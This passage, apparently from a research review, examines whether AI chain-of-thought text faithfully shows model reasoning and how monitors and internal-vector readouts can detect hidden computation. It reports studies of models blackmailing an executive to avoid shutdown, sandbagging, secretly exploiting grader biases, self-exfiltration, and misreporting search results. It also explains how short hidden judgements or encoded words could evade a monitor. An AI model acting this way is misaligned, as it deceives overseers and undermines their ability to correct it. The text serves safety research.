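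A readable answer may have no effect on what the model writes. Zahedi and colleagues show this with another prompt, asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. "Texas" was readable both at "Dallas" and at the last word of the prompt. When they swapped the state for another at the city's name, the answer changed to the new state's capital in 92% of 40 such cases. The same swap at the last word worked in at most 8%. They didn't run this kind of test on the early answers to the 400 questions.

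*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports a direction in the residual stream that predicted the final answer before the reasoning began. Pushing the vectors along that direction changed the answer. When the push led to a wrong answer, some chains of thought supported it with false statements, others made true statements that didn't support it, and a considerable number did both. This shows that an early signal can determine the answer and that the model will write reasoning to fit. As with steering toward a rhyme, the experiment doesn't show how much the model relies on the signal without this intervention.

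Larger models also reach answers early, though this depends on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, two large open reasoning models from 2025. At many points in each chain of thought, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the internal vectors up to that point, made the model stop and answer, and had a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, report which answer, if any, the text had committed to.

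On MMLU, a test that mostly requires recalling facts, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the monitor could identify the answer only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually. They improved at nearly the same rate in DeepSeek-R1, but GPT-OSS still had a considerable gap between the probe and the monitor.

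On one history question, the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer with more than 90% confidence before the model began to reason. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. Comparing the probe with the monitor somewhat exaggerates how much is missing from the text, because the monitor had to report the answer the model had committed to in the text, not work out the answer itself. A knowledgeable reader could often have guessed the answer from the question.

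In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (May 2026) compared when a model internally commits to the correct answer with when that answer appears in its text. They tested nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and counted a model as committed when the logit lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3. Across seven benchmarks, the internal signal and the text agreed on an average of 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches they detected, 58.0% were steps where the model kept writing but the internal signal barely changed.

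These percentages depend heavily on the definitions. The text counts as having reached the answer as soon as the right words appear in it, even if the model is only listing the options. Li and colleagues' finding that the committed answer never changed during steps where the signal barely moved is close to true by definition. A better test was to replace the text of such steps with other text, which changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Much of this text therefore doesn't seem to affect the final answer.

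### What the later reasoning can still do

An early answer may be wrong, and the model can correct it during the rest of its reasoning. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about printing part of a list in Python 3. DeepSeek-R1 first leaned towards an answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38, the reasoning addressed the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

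Expressions of doubt also seem to carry some information. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking were less than half as common in these responses as in the rest, at 0.020 per step compared with 0.045. But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link between when a model expressed doubt and when its internal prediction shifted.

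Stopping a chain of thought early saves a lot of text and lowers accuracy only slightly. When Boppana and colleagues took the probe's answer as soon as its confidence reached 95%, they saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of DeepSeek-R1's accuracy. On GPQA, a threshold of 80% saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. The remaining text mattered for a few questions, but it is hard to know beforehand which ones.

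Li and colleagues found that the internal signal and the text tended to agree less in settings where written reasoning improved accuracy more. Poor agreement on timing therefore doesn't mean the reasoning was useless. For example, the first few steps might produce the answer, while the many later steps add little.

An explanation that comes after the model has settled on an action can also be enough for a monitor. If an agent acts only after it has finished reasoning, the monitor can read the whole text before deciding whether to allow the action, so it matters little that the model settled on the action at the first token. The order does matter if people read the text as an account of how the model decided, or if they stop reading partway through.

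As models improve, early answers may become more common, and newer models may recall answers that older ones had to work out in writing. Boppana and colleagues ran smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 on the same MMLU questions and found that the answer became readable later in the reasoning than it did with the full model. The 1.5-billion-parameter version started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half, while the full model reached high accuracy quickly.

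### Work too deep for one pass

The main reason to expect useful text on harder tasks is that a standard transformer's layers can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps in one forward pass. Any longer chain of steps must pass through the text at some point. Korbak and colleagues argue that many of the most serious harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or a model secretly copying its own weights to another computer, would probably require long planning. If so, some of that planning has to appear in the chain of thought.

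They distinguish this need to think out loud from a tendency to do so. A model may write down its intentions on an easy task because it learned to reason that way, but later training could remove the habit. The need is harder to train away because it comes from the architecture.

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) took the argument further. According to Bürger and colleagues, they argued that monitoring had failed earlier because the model didn't need its reasoning, and that the text becomes monitorable when it does. In their own experiments with necessary reasoning, monitorability was perfect or nearly perfect.

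The thyroid results contradict this stronger claim. Qwen3-8B needed its reasoning to reach the diagnosis, but the patient's sex could affect the result without the model writing anything about it. The results don't contradict the argument by Korbak and colleagues, who claim only that some of the reasoning must appear and warn that the incriminating part may not. Bürger and colleagues suggest a stricter condition, that a factor should become visible when the model has to spend many consecutive passes mainly on it. They haven't tested this, and a model might still write about something else during those passes.

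An experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives direct evidence that written steps can do work that a model would otherwise do in its internal vectors. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each token position in Claude Sonnet 4.5, over a range of layers. This barely affected the model's performance on MMLU multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgements. On GSM8K maths problems, the removal hurt performance much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that writing down intermediate results reduces the need to hold them in the J-space.

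The experiment's design probably contributes to the difference. The experiment did not remove any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens, because removing those could simply prevent the model from saying what it was about to say. An intermediate result that the model is about to write is usually one of those words, so it survives. When the model answers directly, it is never about to write that result, so the result can be removed. Written steps may still help, as the experiment concluded, but this makes it hard to tell how much they reduce the load on the J-space. The contrast with MMLU also fits the results on early answers, since a model that mostly has to recall a fact has few intermediate results to hold or write down.

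The necessity argument weakens as more steps fit into one pass. Balesni and colleagues note that if models were fundamentally unable to combine two facts without writing, many complex agent tasks would also require written reasoning. Models turned out to be able to combine two facts without writing, and GPT-6 Astra can probably chain four or five. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* says that 2025 models are typically monitorable when they need their reasoning, but warns that changes in training or architecture could end this. A looped model, for example, can take more steps before it has to write anything.

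### Width adds work without adding depth

Even if depth stayed fixed, the necessity argument would apply only to work that has to happen in sequence. Suppose the layers have room for five dependent steps. A plan with 30 dependent steps has to pass through the text at least five times. But 30 separate questions of five steps each don't have to pass through it, provided the model has enough width and token positions to work on them in parallel.

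A chain of thought with a thousand tokens involves a thousand passes, and each pass could include a short check unrelated to the word the model is writing, such as whether the conversation looks like a test or whether anyone is likely to review a certain file. The result could change what the model does without any long plan. The absence of suspicious text is therefore better evidence against a long hidden plan than against a short hidden judgement.

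This may be one reason why monitors have had uneven success. Bürger and colleagues note that monitors reliably caught models cheating on coding tasks but had mixed results with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Exploiting a flaw in a coding task often takes several steps that depend on each other. Giving a wrong answer on purpose may need only a brief decision and the right answer, which the model may already have.

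Small influences can also add up across passes, and a limit on depth doesn't prevent this. In the thyroid experiment, the patient's sex could affect the written reasoning a little at a time, even without a separate chain of reasoning.

There is less evidence that current models carry out demanding side tasks. Even with filler, Claude Opus 4.5 applied a simple hidden rule less than half the time, and the intermediate results in DeepSeek V3's filler dots were for the question it had to answer. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, a sum competed with an unrelated topic for room in the J-space. Nobody has shown a language model completing two multi-step chains in a single pass. These results come from models weaker than GPT-6 Astra, so they may underestimate what the strongest models can do. In *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?*, Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) also found that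 training can teach models to do multi-step work that their written reasoning doesn't show.

The necessity argument also requires that people can understand what passes through the text. A model could encode an intermediate result in a choice between two harmless words, much as it could in its choice of filler. Models have little reason to do this by default, but training that penalises suspicious reasoning could give them one. Korbak and colleagues therefore warn that rewarding models for how their reasoning looks, even for keeping it short or inoffensive, may make it a less accurate record of how they reach their decisions.

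### Reading the vectors as well

If some of the work never reaches the text, it makes sense to read the internal vectors too. Gurnee and colleagues did this with the J-lens in a test where Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, received information that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Before the model had written anything, the readout included words such as "leverage", "threat" and "fictional".

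Removing directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" cut the share of responses in which the model wrote that it was being tested from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Recognising the test was probably part of why the model had behaved well, although removing so many directions could have had other effects. The model's written reasoning already showed that it usually suspected a test, and the intervention added evidence that this suspicion affected its behaviour.

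In another case, the readout included information missing from the response. Claude Opus 4.5 searched for news about AI interpretability research and received fabricated results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported invented progress instead. A reader couldn't tell from the response alone whether the model had overlooked the results or distrusted them. The top words in the readout at the fabricated text included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had distrusted the results.

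The J-lens can also reveal traces of a hidden aim. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the systems that grade its answers and to conceal this from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the J-lens readout even when the prompt was a simple multiplication. The logit lens didn't show these words, and they never appeared in a comparison model without this training. But Gurnee and colleagues knew which words to look for, which an auditor usually wouldn't.

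A suspicious word in the readout may partly reflect a topic from the model's training, so it isn't necessarily evidence of a plan. In a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the readout at the start of replies to ordinary requests. Many of these words were already there at an earlier stage, after the model had read documents about ways to cheat but before it learned to cheat through reinforcement learning.

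Different internal methods suit different failures. The probe built by Boppana and colleagues can detect an early answer, but training it requires knowing the question and the possible answers. The J-lens can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for, so it is more useful for detecting a parallel computation. Neither is well suited to finding an influence that the chain of thought omits. The patient's sex is in the record, so the corresponding word may well appear in a readout whether or not it affects the diagnosis. Researchers would still have to change the fact or the vector and check whether the diagnosis changes.

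Automatic processing is a more serious limit. Claude could continue a text with lines of the right length while no numbers appeared in the J-lens readout. Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised misbehaviour might also bypass the J-space, and they don't consider monitoring the J-space sufficient for safety. The lens also lists single tokens without showing how they relate, so a readout with "file", "delete" and "user" could mean that the user asked the model to delete a file, or that the model is about to delete one the user needs.

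Written reasoning usually makes such relations clear, so the two sources complement each other. A monitor could read the text for the stated plan and use the readout to look for concepts missing from the text. This would take little compute, but it requires access to the model's internal vectors, which usually only the developer has for commercial models.

Models that reason in continuous thoughts would lose much of this protection, because even a long chain of dependent steps can continue from one pass to the next without appearing in words. Korbak and colleagues suggest studying hybrid designs that keep some of the reasoning readable.

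Success at decoding continuous thoughts in small models is only mildly reassuring. Dilgren and Wiegreffe could recover many solutions to maths problems, but the models had learned their thoughts from written solutions, and the researchers knew what a correct solution looked like. Thoughts learned purely from rewards for good results might not resemble written steps at all. The published J-lenses also come from ordinary text, where every position holds a token, so researchers would have to test whether the method works on vectors that a model feeds back to itself. If a lens misses an intermediate result in a model that reasons in words, the result may still appear in the text when a later step needs it, but in a model with continuous thoughts it may never appear anywhere else.
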